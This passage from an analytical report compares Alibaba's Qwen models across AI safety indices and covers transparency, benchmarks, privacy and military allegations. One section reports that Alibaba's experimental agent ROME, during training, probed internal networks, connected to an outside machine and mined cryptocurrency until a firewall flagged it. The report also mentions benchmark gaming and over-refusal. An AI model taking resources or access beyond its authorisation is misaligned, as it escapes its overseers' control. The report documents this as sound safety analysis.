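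DeepSeek and Z.ai each lost at least 0.38 over the same period, and the staff recorded nothing new about their governance either. All three companies fell by at least a third of a point on unchanged evidence, which suggests that the graders became stricter. The panel had changed slightly, and some of the remaining reviewers may have changed their minds. In its December summary, the Institute cited Alibaba's Code of Ethics as a sign that employees had somewhere to report concerns. In July it quoted the criticism of the Zhou case, which had been on the sheet both times.

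The July sheet also listed new California and Illinois laws that require AI developers to give employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, and its entries for Anthropic and Meta were stronger. By comparison, a code of ethics from 2014 probably looked weaker, even against fixed standards.

Z.ai got an F because it gave the reviewers even less information. It has no public whistleblowing policy, skipped the whistleblowing questions in the Institute's survey, and scored 0 on all 29 items. It had also started 0.26 points behind Alibaba, so a similar drop put it in the F band.

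## Transparency about models, risks and policy

Alibaba's grade for information sharing in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index fell from a D+ in December 2025 to a D in July 2026. The Institute's reviewers considered how openly a company deals with the public, governments and the Institute itself, and which pledges it has joined. In December 2025, Alibaba also scored 26 out of 100 on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which checks whether a developer has disclosed 100 specific pieces of information about one model.

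### Alibaba's ten entries in the Index

The Future of Life Institute's staff gave the July reviewers one entry on Alibaba for each of the domain's ten indicators. The last column shows what the companies that disclosed the most did.

| Indicator | Alibaba's entry | Stronger entries |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Not published | Anthropic publishes its prompts and logs changes |
| Behaviour specification | None | Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed ones |
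| G7 Hiroshima AI Process report | None; not based in a G7 country | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted reports |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | No public stance | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed |
| Seoul summit commitments | Not signed | Seven companies signed, and five of them have published a safety framework |
| The Institute's survey | No reply | Five companies replied |
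| Superintelligence statement | No signatures | Z.ai's chief executive signed |
| Serious incident reporting | A description of two Chinese regulations | Anthropic has a procedure for notifying authorities and publishes reports on misuse |
| Openness about extreme risks | Leaders rarely discuss them publicly | Anthropic's chief executive often does |
| Engagement on safety regulation | Helped draft a Chinese standard on labelling AI content | Anthropic endorsed safety bills in California and Illinois |

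A system prompt is text that a developer puts before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. A behaviour specification is a longer document that describes the values and priorities the developer wants the model to have, with examples of difficult cases. Only Anthropic publishes both. OpenAI publishes a specification of about 28,000 words, xAI publishes system prompts, and the other six companies publish neither. Google DeepMind is one of those six and still got a B-, so not publishing these documents can't explain most of the gap between Alibaba and the leaders.

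The entry on serious incidents lists no action by Alibaba itself. It describes Chinese rules that require AI providers to remove unlawful content, adjust their models where necessary and report the matter to the authorities. The Institute's staff used the same text for DeepSeek and Z.ai, and noted that the rules have no direct connection to catastrophic events. The reports go to regulators, so the public learns little from them. OpenAI told the Institute that it has no policy of notifying any outside body, but it has published reports on malicious uses of its models since February 2024. A reviewer who cares about public disclosure would prefer OpenAI's record, even though the law requires Alibaba to report some things that OpenAI may keep private.

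Alibaba's best entry is on regulation. It helped draft a binding national standard that requires AI services to put visible and hidden labels on the content they generate. The staff recorded no attempt by Alibaba to weaken a safety law, while an industry group that represents Google and Meta opposed the Illinois bill. But a Western researcher would find private lobbying in Beijing much harder to discover than a trade association's published comments in Illinois.

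Alibaba fits only part of the Institute's description of a D in this domain. It discloses little, but its leaders say little about extreme risks and don't dismiss them. Mistral, whose chief executive has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", got a D-.

### Five pledges organised outside China

Half of the ten indicators record whether a company joined an initiative organised outside China: the G7 reporting scheme, the EU code, the Seoul commitments, the Institute's survey and the Institute's superintelligence statement. Alibaba has joined none. If the ten indicators were weighted equally, these five would make up a twelfth of the overall score. Going from an F to an A on all five would then raise Alibaba's overall score by about 0.33, from 0.87 to 1.20, still below Meta's 1.32.

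The reviewers don't seem to have graded that way. The table below counts xAI's partial signature of the EU code and the signature of Z.ai's chief executive, but not signatures by ordinary employees.

| Company | Joined, out of 5 | Information sharing grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | B+ |
| OpenAI | 4 | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | B- |
| Z.ai | 3 | D |
| Meta | 2 | D+ |
| xAI | 2 | D |
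| Mistral | 2 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | D |
| DeepSeek | 0 | D- |

The three leaders joined the most pledges, but they also publish the most, so it's hard to tell how much the pledges helped their grades. Among the other six companies, the pledges made little visible difference. Z.ai joined three and got the same grade as Alibaba, and Mistral joined two and got a lower one.

The five are also quite different. The G7 scheme is a questionnaire about safety practices, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The Institute's staff noted beside Alibaba's blank entry that the company isn't based in a G7 country. This reads like an excuse on Alibaba's behalf, but the staff let the reviewers decide whether to accept it.

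The EU code seems the most relevant to Alibaba. Signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Alibaba Cloud advertises contract terms for moving European customers' data abroad, so European law matters to its business. Meta declined to sign the code, and Alibaba has not said whether it will, so customers don't know how Alibaba intends to comply with the Act.

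The Seoul commitments are the best evidence of safety practice among the five, because outsiders can check whether signatories published the safety frameworks they promised. Z.ai and Mistral both signed but have published none. Alibaba made no such promise, and it hasn't published a framework either.

There is a reasonable case for scoring companies on whether they answer the survey. The Institute publishes the replies, so a company that won't answer withholds information from the public as well as the Institute.

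However, the indicator measures cooperation with one rater. A company that published the same facts on its own website would get no credit for them here. The indicator also records only whether a company replied, so Z.ai, which skipped the whole whistleblowing section, has the same entry as Anthropic, which answered it at length. The Institute benefits from a high response rate, which gives it a reason to reward replies whatever they contain. Companies that don't reply already leave reviewers with less evidence in other domains, so dropping the indicator would be cleaner.

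The case for scoring the superintelligence statement is weaker. The public can learn from a signature what a company's leaders think about policy, but nothing about their models. A company could disclose every test result it has and still disagree with a ban on superintelligence. A signature may also mean little. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the statement, but Z.ai got an F for existential safety in July. The Institute also lists employees' signatures (six at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI), but these reflect the employees' views more than their employers'.

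### Why the grade fell from a D+ to a D

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, six got a lower grade for information sharing in July, and Google DeepMind and Meta got a higher one. Alibaba's grade fell by one step, Z.ai's by two, and xAI's and DeepSeek's by three each.

The Institute doesn't mention Alibaba in its published comments on the domain, so its reasons are unknown. The staff marked new evidence about several other companies as updates, but Alibaba's entries contain none, and nothing in them looks like a recent setback.

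One plausible explanation is that reviewers gave less credit for following Chinese law. In December, the Future of Life Institute listed one piece of progress for Alibaba, its work on the labelling standard, and reported that reviewers had commended safety practices that Chinese regulation requires. In July, the standard was still on the grading sheet but no longer among Alibaba's highlights. The Institute wrote instead that Alibaba's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership".

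Alibaba had also not followed some advice that was fairly easy to act on. In December the Institute recommended that it complete the survey, take part in international voluntary standards efforts and consider signing the EU code. By June it had not answered the new survey, and its entries on the code and the other schemes were still blank. A reviewer who remembered the advice might have marked Alibaba down for not following it, even though the company's record had not changed.

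The American rules used for comparison had also become more demanding. The July sheet quoted a California law that gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and a New York law that gives them 72 hours. Both laws shorten the limit to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger. Compared with these laws, the Chinese duty to report unlawful content may have looked less impressive than it did in December.

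The drop could also be as small as 0.01, in which case the change of panel alone could explain it.

### How Stanford's index produces a score

Stanford CRFM launched the FMTI in 2023 with the stated aims of measuring transparency and encouraging developers to share more. The 2025 edition scores developers out of 100, giving one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators they meet.

For each indicator, Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives the score, the reason for it, the evidence, the scoring rule and an example of an answer that would earn the point. Readers can therefore dispute individual points, which they can't do with the Index's confidential grades. Stanford's researchers compiled the report without Alibaba's help, mainly from the Qwen 3 technical report, Alibaba's websites and the pages where it publishes its models.

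The points in the report add up to 26. Grouped by subject, they fall as follows:

| Subject | Alibaba's points | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 | 20 |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 1 | 9 |
| Development stages, code, staff and cost | 2 | 5 |
| Design, access and capabilities | 7 | 12 |
| Risks, safeguards and release decisions | 0 | 12 |
| Versions, distribution and terms | 5 | 6 |
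| Who uses the model, and for what | 0 | 12 |
| Flaws, incidents and feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Model behaviour, customer safeguards and usage rules | 7 | 14 |
| Oversight, whistleblowing and government commitments | 1 | 3 |

Alibaba scores well on the information customers and programmers need to use Qwen 3. It scores zero in three groups totaling 31 indicators, including every indicator about risk. Even if it had earned all 12 points for risks, safeguards and release decisions, its total would have been 38.

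### What earned a point and what didn't

Alibaba scored 0 on the data acquisition indicator, which covers how a developer obtained its training data, because the researchers could not tell which methods it had used overall, such as crawling the web or buying licences. Its technical report does describe data in 119 languages and dialects, text extracted from PDF-like documents by an older Qwen model, and trillions of tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or part of one) written by other Qwen models. Stanford's example of a successful answer names the methods used and rules out the others in two sentences.

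Alibaba got the point for data size because it gave a figure of 36 trillion tokens. It got no points for the names of its public datasets, its web crawler or the outlets whose material it licensed. The researchers found a Chinese web page suggesting a deal with the state broadcaster China Media Group, but Alibaba's own documents don't mention it.

The privacy policy for Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chatbot, allows the company to use "de-identified user content" to improve its services and AI models. Stanford has one indicator for the sources of such data and another for how users learn about it. Alibaba came close to meeting both but scored 0 on each because it doesn't say whether its other products also contribute data. Qwen Chat users can still learn from the policy that their own content may be used.

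Alibaba scored 0 on risk evaluations. To earn the point, a developer must publish measured results for most of the risks it has identified, when it releases the model. The researchers found no such results for Qwen 3 and no list of risks, only scattered references to safety. Alibaba also scored 0 for outside testing before release, risk thresholds and its methods of reducing risk.

These zeros may not describe newer Qwen models. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with "more transparent disclosure of misalignment propensity than its peers", meaning it shared more about its model's tendency to act against its developers' or users' intentions. But the Institute's staff found no mention of tests for whether the model could help with biological or chemical weapons, so the gap in the most serious category remained.

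Some of the points that Alibaba received look generous. It got one for naming its computing provider, based on a statement that Alibaba Cloud developed Qwen. It got another for explaining how it enforces its usage policy, based on one sentence in which it says that it "may use automated detection and monitoring mechanisms". It got a third for describing how it wants the model to respond, based on a phrase about "helpfulness, engagement, and style". The Institute gave no credit for this sort of description because its rules for behaviour specifications exclude brief, high-level ones.

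The scorecards also differ on government commitments. One gave Alibaba a point for joining China's AI Safety and Security Commitments, a pledge among Chinese developers. Its rule asks for an exhaustive list of commitments, and the researchers decided that this one was enough. The Institute's information sharing sheet has no indicator that this pledge would meet.

A different scorer could easily have given Alibaba 23 or 30 instead of 26, but probably not 40. A reply from Alibaba might have raised the score a great deal. Stanford rewards openness about bad practice as much as about good practice, so a developer gets the bug bounty or whistleblowing point if it states that it has no bug bounty or no whistleblowing policy. This option exists for more than 20 of the 74 indicators on which Alibaba scored 0. If Alibaba could truthfully have answered "no" to all of them, it would have raised its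 score from 26 to at least 46 without making its models any safer.

### Why open weights don't bring a high score

Stanford awards one point for publishing a model's weights, and publication probably helped Alibaba earn about seven others. For example, a file that accompanies the weights earned it the point for a detailed description of the architecture. Some of the other points came from the licence, which doesn't restrict who may use the downloaded model or for what purpose. That gave Alibaba a clear enough answer to the indicators on permitted users and permitted uses. A reviewer worried about misuse would probably count the same licence against Alibaba.

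Nobody can tell from the weights which websites Alibaba took data from, the terms of any licensing deal or how many chips it used. The technical report gives some of this information, but Alibaba wrote it to show other engineers how the models work and how well they perform. It describes every training stage and gives results on dozens of capability benchmarks, but omits the computing power, energy and cost. It also omits how many of the test questions had appeared in the training data, which Alibaba had disclosed for an earlier generation, Qwen 2. Developers have reasons to keep quiet about data in particular, since a list of sources could help competitors and copyright lawyers.

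Open release also makes the questions about usage harder to answer. Once people run a model on their own machines, Alibaba can't see how many people use it or what they do with it. The company has published some usage figures, including 300 million downloads of Qwen models, 100,000 models that other people built from them, and 200 million users of its Quark assistant in China. None of these earned a point, because Stanford CRFM asks for monthly queries through each main channel and a ranked list of products. Alibaba could at least supply figures for its own cloud service.

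A closed model such as Qwen3-Max would lose the points for weights and architecture, and possibly several more, so Alibaba's score of 26 is more likely to overstate than understate how open it is about its closed models.

### IBM and the other developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. Alibaba scored 14 points below the 2025 average. The drop may not be entirely due to companies becoming more secretive, because Stanford had said from the start that it would adjust the indicators between editions. It is therefore safer to compare companies within the 2025 edition than to compare their scores across years.

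IBM ranked first in Stanford's transparency index. The index measures only how thoroughly a developer documents its model, so a less capable model with complete documentation scores higher than a more capable one with gaps. IBM has never been in the AI Safety Index, because its models are not among the most capable. It sells mostly to businesses, whose lawyers and auditors want to know where the training data came from, and it probably gives away fewer valuable secrets by disclosing this.

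The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that Stanford scored all finished in the middle of its ranking. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers suggest that the largest AI companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from being very transparent. If that's right, a low rank may embarrass Alibaba less than it would an American company, since few of Alibaba's Chinese customers are likely to follow a Stanford ranking.

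Anthropic got the best information sharing grade in the July Index, a B+, and was one of the five companies in the middle of Stanford's table. The Institute's reviewers credited it for supporting safety laws and for publishing its constitution, which sets out the values it wants its model to have. Stanford awards a few points at most for the constitution and none for supporting safety laws. Stanford also has 29 indicators on data, computing power and energy, topics that the Institute's information sharing domain leaves out.

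## Safety benchmarks, incidents and military use

Alibaba's best grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is for current harms, where it rose from a D+ (1.43) in December 2025 to a C- in July 2026. A C- starts at 1.7, so Alibaba gained at least 0.27 points.

This domain relies more on measured model behaviour than the other five do. Four of its nine indicators are collections of test results from outside organisations. Three others cover user privacy, watermarks on AI-generated content, and safeguards against fine-tuning (further training that changes how a model behaves). The last two, new in July, cover serious safety incidents and military use.

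### What the benchmarks measure

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's responses. The Institute's staff copied results from four public collections and ran no tests of their own.

- HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests. They cover simple dangerous requests, social bias, hostile questioning, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), and whether a model can refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones too. Scores run from 0 to 1.
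- AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk, which its makers took from regulations and company policies. The score is the share of requests that the model appropriately refuses.
- TrustLLM uses more than 30 datasets to score truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics, again from 0 to 1.
- The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, publishes six tests. They measure whether attackers can hijack an AI agent, whether a model helps with hazardous virology, how overconfident it is, whether it lies under pressure, and how often it deceives or harms others in text-based games. Lower scores are better.

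The Future of Life Institute values the Center's tests because their results don't automatically improve as models get larger, so a developer can't easily pass off a more capable model as a safer one.

### Qwen's results in July 2026

The table gives the average score on each collection and the company's grade for the whole domain. Meta's Muse Spark had no results on any of the four.

| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | Current harms grade |
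|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B- |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C- |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D- |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
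| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

Qwen had the highest HELM Safety score of the eight models. It tied with GPT-5.5 at 0.99 on resisting jailbreaks and did best on the test of refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. On that test, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored only 0.46 despite coming first on AIR-Bench, so it may have got its AIR-Bench score partly by refusing too much, which Qwen seems to have avoided.

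Some of the HELM figures look unreliable. Gemini scored 0.00 on the bias test, but its published average of 0.87 matches the average of the other four tests, so it apparently excludes the zero. DeepSeek's score on the same test fell from 0.97 in December to 0.49 for a newer model in July. The bias test gives credit only for exact matches, so a model might lose credit for a correct answer worded differently. Without the bias test, DeepSeek's average would be nearly 0.9, though Qwen would still be well ahead.

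Qwen tied for third with Claude Opus 4.7 on AIR-Bench. Its weakest area, at 0.78, was system and operational risks, which include cybersecurity. It came second on TrustLLM, but that ranking means very little because seven of the eight models scored between 0.57 and 0.62.

### Where Qwen did badly

Qwen came fifth on the Center for AI Safety's tests, but it comes seventh, ahead of only Mistral, if the agent hijacking test is left out for every company. The Future of Life Institute listed no Qwen result for that test, so Qwen's average covers only the other five. The other companies' averages include it, and most of them did poorly on it. Alibaba's previous flagship, Qwen3-Max, got 87.2 on the hijacking test in December, so a new result would probably not have helped.

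Qwen's virology score of 99.5 is the most worrying result. The score is probably the percentage of hazardous expert-level questions that a model did not refuse, which would mean Qwen refused almost none. Gemini also scored 99.5. This result is also the easiest to misread, because the staff define the score as how often a model refuses these questions, which would make 99.5 excellent. But they also say that lower scores are better, and the published averages count a high virology score against a model. Their definition would also make DeepSeek and Mistral, both at 100, the most cautious developers and Anthropic, at 42.3, the least, which is implausible.

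A reviewer who took the definition literally would have credited Alibaba for caution on one of the most dangerous subjects in the Index. The December edition, where Qwen3-Max scored 100, had the same contradiction.

Qwen's good HELM score and poor virology score are compatible. Many HELM prompts ask for something plainly harmful, while the virology questions deal with expert laboratory problems that a legitimate researcher might also have. Qwen seems to be good at refusing plainly harmful requests but bad at refusing the virology questions. Concordia AI's tests of Qwen models examine severe risks, like those the virology questions raise, separately.

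Qwen also had the second-worst overconfidence score, 66.3, again ahead of only Mistral. On lying under pressure it scored 38.5, better than Gemini (53.8) and Grok (48.3) but much worse than GLM 5.1 (15.8) and GPT-5.5 (9.9).

### The December results and the model they describe

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed these AIR-Bench scores:

| Model | AIR-Bench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 |
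| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.71 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 |

Alibaba was also third on this benchmark, well ahead of the other Chinese companies. By July its score had risen by 0.07, while Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had each gained at least 0.30.

In the rest of that edition, the Future of Life Institute assessed Alibaba's closed flagship, Qwen3-Max, rather than the open-weight Qwen3 235B. Z.ai's entry had the same mismatch, since the Institute graded the company mainly on GLM-4.6. The Institute had no HELM Safety score for Qwen because Stanford had not tested Qwen3-Max.

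The mismatch continued in July, when all four benchmark results were for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview but the staff assessed Alibaba's safeguards, privacy and risk evaluations mostly on Qwen 3.5 Max. A good benchmark score for the newer model is only weak evidence about the older one.

These changes of model make it hard to say how much safer Qwen became. The Center for AI Safety's tests give the best comparison, because the Institute used Alibaba's closed Max models both times. In December, Qwen3-Max had the worst average among the eight companies' models, at 71.3. On the five tests with results in both editions, Alibaba's average improved from 68.1 to 56.3. Much of that gain came from the game that measures deception. Five of the six rivals with results in both editions also improved by more than 10 points on that game, so a change in the test could explain part of Alibaba's gain, although Qwen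 also improved on overconfidence and lying.

### How much the benchmarks affected the grade

In December the Future of Life Institute advised Alibaba to do substantially better on truthfulness, fairness and safety benchmarks. By July it had dropped that advice and listed "stronger-than-expected benchmark performance" among Alibaba's highlights. The new test results, including one from HELM Safety that was missing in December, are probably the main reason the grade rose.

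Alibaba's missing HELM Safety result may have lowered its score in December. DeepSeek scored 1.67 in the domain against Alibaba's 1.43, even though DeepSeek's AIR-Bench score was far lower. DeepSeek had a respectable 0.87 on HELM Safety and a better average on the Center for AI Safety's tests, where Alibaba came last.

Benchmarks alone don't determine the grade. In July, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had identical averages on three of the four benchmark collections, and Grok did better on the fourth, but xAI got an F and Google DeepMind a C. Reviewers failed xAI largely because Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, including minors, on a huge scale.

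Google's higher grade than Alibaba's is harder to explain, because Qwen beat Gemini on all four published averages and Google faces lawsuits over chatbots and users' suicides. Google has better watermarking and lets business customers keep their data out of training, which may have made the difference. Reviewers may also have had more confidence in Google because it publishes more, although the domain is supposed to cover outcomes.

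One reviewer thought the domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and others compared passing these benchmarks to clearing basic functionality. In December a reviewer warned that benchmarks are narrow and that developers sometimes game them. The Institute treats the scores as a floor, which seems right for Alibaba. Its C- is evidence that Qwen usually refuses obviously harmful requests, but not that it is safe against a skilled attacker.

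### Safeguards against fine-tuning

The Future of Life Institute assesses whether a company stops users from removing a model's safety measures through fine-tuning. Its staff recorded that Alibaba protects the weights of its frontier model but has fully released the weights of other models, including some in the Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 series, without safeguards against tampering.

This is better than the entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which publish the weights of their best models. It is similar to the entries for OpenAI and Google, which also keep their strongest models closed and release weaker ones. The staff credited OpenAI and Google with letting customers fine-tune models on the companies' own platforms, but recorded no such service for Alibaba. OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service.

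Alibaba's result therefore depends on where the line is drawn between frontier and non-frontier models. In December, Qwen3 235B was on the unprotected side of that line. Alibaba's AIR-Bench score of 0.79 came from the same model, so it applies only to the model as Alibaba released it, not to versions users have retrained.

A developer can estimate this danger before release by fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks and measuring the result. OpenAI told the Institute that it did this for biological and cyber capabilities before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. Alibaba did not answer the survey, so its practice is unknown.

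### Watermarks and Chinese law

The staff gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai a single shared entry of "Yes" on watermarking, but cited no evidence about any of their products. The entry describes the Chinese labelling standard that Alibaba helped to draft. In July the staff added that the government had acted against companies that broke the rules.

An enforced legal duty is decent evidence that Alibaba labels content on its Chinese services. But the Institute's definition also covers real-world implementation, including how accurately people can detect the marks and how well the marks survive editing. Google's entry describes SynthID, a working system that hides a pattern in the text or image itself, and a detection tool that approved journalists and researchers can use.

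The Chinese standard requires visible labels on content that might mislead people, and hidden information in the file about who generated it. A hidden pattern in the content itself is optional. OpenAI also attaches hidden information to image files, but the staff entered this as "No watermarking" because users can remove it. Alibaba's "Yes" seems generous by comparison, though the standard also requires visible labels, which the staff did not record for OpenAI.

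Open weights also limit the rule's reach. It applies to companies that provide AI services, so text from a Qwen model that someone runs on their own computer probably has no label.

### User privacy

All nine companies train on at least some users' conversations by default. Alibaba is the only one for which the Future of Life Institute recorded that users cannot keep their de-identified content out of training. Anthropic lets users opt out of training, and OpenAI, Google and Mistral exempt business customers of certain products. Z.ai's entry includes a Chinese government centre's finding that its chatbot had collected more information than users authorised.

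The Chinese rules that the staff summarised for reviewers bar AI providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or illegally keeping identifiable records. Users can also ask to see, correct or delete their data. The summary includes no right to refuse the use of their data for training, so Chinese law did not improve Alibaba's entry on this point, although it had for watermarking.

Open weights helped Alibaba on privacy, because Alibaba never receives patients' data when a hospital runs a Qwen model on its own machines. The staff recorded that Alibaba's less powerful models are available for this but its frontier weights are not. However, reviewers had to count the same releases against Alibaba on fine-tuning.

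### The agent that acted without permission

The Future of Life Institute recorded one serious incident for Alibaba, under the heading "Agentic behaviors without permission". It involved ROME, an experimental 30-billion-parameter AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks). Alibaba was training ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks repeatedly and gets a reward for success.

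During a routine training run, Alibaba's AI agent ROME began exploring the company's internal network without being told to. It also made an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of Alibaba's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers running the training had not noticed, but Alibaba's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic, which turned out to coincide with particular training episodes. Alibaba's team described the incident in a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues about the system used to train the agent.

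Reviewers said that Alibaba had "properly addressed" the incident and praised its openness about misalignment, of which this is the clearest example on the domain's grading sheet. An outside safeguard worked, and Alibaba published an embarrassing result that it could probably have kept quiet. The account includes no mention of harm to anyone outside the company. By contrast, DeepSeek never replied to the researchers who found one of its databases open to the public, although somebody secured it within about half an hour of their warning. xAI first responded to the outcry over Grok's images by blaming users.

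The case for leniency has limits. An agent taking computing power and connecting to outside machines without instructions is close to what people fear when they worry about losing control of AI. A more capable agent might have avoided the firewall. The Institute's account also describes no later change to Alibaba's training, so it's unclear what "properly addressed" refers to.

The staff most likely put some of Z.ai's survey answers under Alibaba's name. Under the incident, they cited question 32 of the company survey and listed emergency measures for Alibaba, including the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, a live emergency drill in the past year, a round-the-clock duty roster, and government contacts. But Alibaba returned no survey. The list matches Z.ai's published answers to that question almost word for word, and it is missing from Z.ai's own entry on incidents.

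It's impossible to know how many reviewers relied on the list. If a reviewer weighted the nine indicators equally, lowering this one from a B to a D would reduce that reviewer's mark for the domain by 0.22. If every reviewer did this, Alibaba's C- could easily become a D+ again, and its overall score would fall by about 0.04, leaving it sixth.

### The military allegations

The Future of Life Institute lists one undisputed link between Alibaba and a Chinese arms maker, the state-owned Norinco. The two companies co-founded Qianxun SI in 2015 and worked together in 2019 on uses of BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. Both projects predate Qwen, and neither shows that Alibaba supplied AI to the military.

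The US government's allegations are more serious. In October 2025 Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, told Congress the Pentagon had concluded that Alibaba belonged on its list of companies that aid the Chinese military. In November the Financial Times reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba provides technical support for Chinese military "operations" against targets in the United States. The newspaper said it could not verify the claims. The Institute's evidence, which runs to 3 June 2026, includes no decision to put Alibaba on the list.

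Alibaba called the allegations "completely false" and described the anonymous leak as a "malicious PR operation" to undermine a trade deal between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because the Institute cites no public evidence that would let them check the memo. The US government may have intelligence that it won't publish, but it is also competing with China in trade and technology. It has gone somewhat further against Z.ai, which the Commerce Department put on a trade blacklist in January 2025, saying the company had helped modernise China's military. Z.ai said the decision had no factual basis.

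Several Western companies openly do military work, which Alibaba denies doing for China. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and defence brings in 10% to 15% of Mistral's revenue. The indicator also covers the rules a company sets for such work. Anthropic refuses to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The staff recorded no comparable limits at Alibaba. Its licence for the open-weight Qwen 3 models doesn't restrict how they are used, so an army could use them without Alibaba's help or knowledge.

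Reviewers explicitly weighed military work for only one of the nine companies, Anthropic, which they criticised over its Pentagon contracts and a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. The allegations against Alibaba therefore probably had little effect on its C- grade.

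## Concordia AI's tests of Qwen models

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor gives numerical scores to AI models, not to the companies that develop them, and has no equivalent of the D- that the Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba Cloud in July 2026. The scores are still useful in Alibaba's case because the company publishes so little about its own tests for the most serious dangers. Concordia AI built the monitor partly because developers' assessments of themselves follow no common standard and nobody independently checks them. One-off tests by outsiders can't track changes over time. The monitor's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, covered 50 models from 15 developers around the world.

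### How a model gets a Risk Index

The monitor covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It uses capability benchmarks, which measure whether a model knows or can do things that would help an attacker, and safety benchmarks, which measure whether it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks and tells the truth. High scores are bad on the capability benchmarks and good on the safety benchmarks.

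| Benchmark | What it measures | Results in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Exploiting software vulnerabilities | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking exercises | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Troubleshooting laboratory protocols | Four models beat human experts |
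| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology prompts | 40% of models refused more than 80% of them |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology prompts | 15% of models refused more than 80% of them |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry prompts | 30% of models refused more than 80% of them |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 |

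Concordia AI summarizes its test results as a Capability Score and a Safety Score, then combines the two into a Risk Index for each area. The index rises as a model becomes more capable and falls as it becomes safer. If a developer's next model is much better at biology but refuses as often as the last one, its Risk Index rises. This happened across the industry in 2025 with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. They scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety.

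The choice of benchmark considerably affects how strong the industry's safeguards appear. SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio both measure refusals in biology, but a much larger share of models refused over 80% of harmful prompts on SciKnowEval. On SOSBench-Bio, 35% of models refused fewer than 20%.

Concordia AI also has to decide how much a high Safety Score should offset a high Capability Score. Its second list, the Risk Pareto Frontier, doesn't require this judgement. A model is on the list if no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. Suppose one model scores 80 for capability and 70 for safety, a second scores 60 and 30, and a third scores 55 and 50. The third is off the list because the second is both more capable and less safe. The first two are on it, and the list doesn't show which of them is more dangerous. Most of the models on Concordia AI's list were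 reasoning models.

### Qwen's rise and fall in 2025

The first report described how the Risk Index of each family of models had changed over the previous year.

| Model family | Cyber, biological and chemical risk | Loss-of-control risk |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Consistently low | Consistently low |
| GPT (OpenAI) | Consistently low | Consistently low |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Early spike, then a fall | No fall reported |
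| DeepSeek | Early spike, then a fall | No fall reported |
| Grok (xAI) | No clear trend reported | Sharp rise |

Models from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, followed the same trend as Qwen and DeepSeek. Biological risk rose steeply in Hunyuan, the model family of the Chinese company Tencent.

Qwen's index could have fallen because Alibaba's newer models refused more harmful requests, or because some of them were less capable. Alibaba was releasing stronger flagship models throughout this period, so better safeguards are the more likely explanation. But it also releases many small models, and a few weak ones late in the year could have lowered the family's trend without any change in how Alibaba trains for safety.

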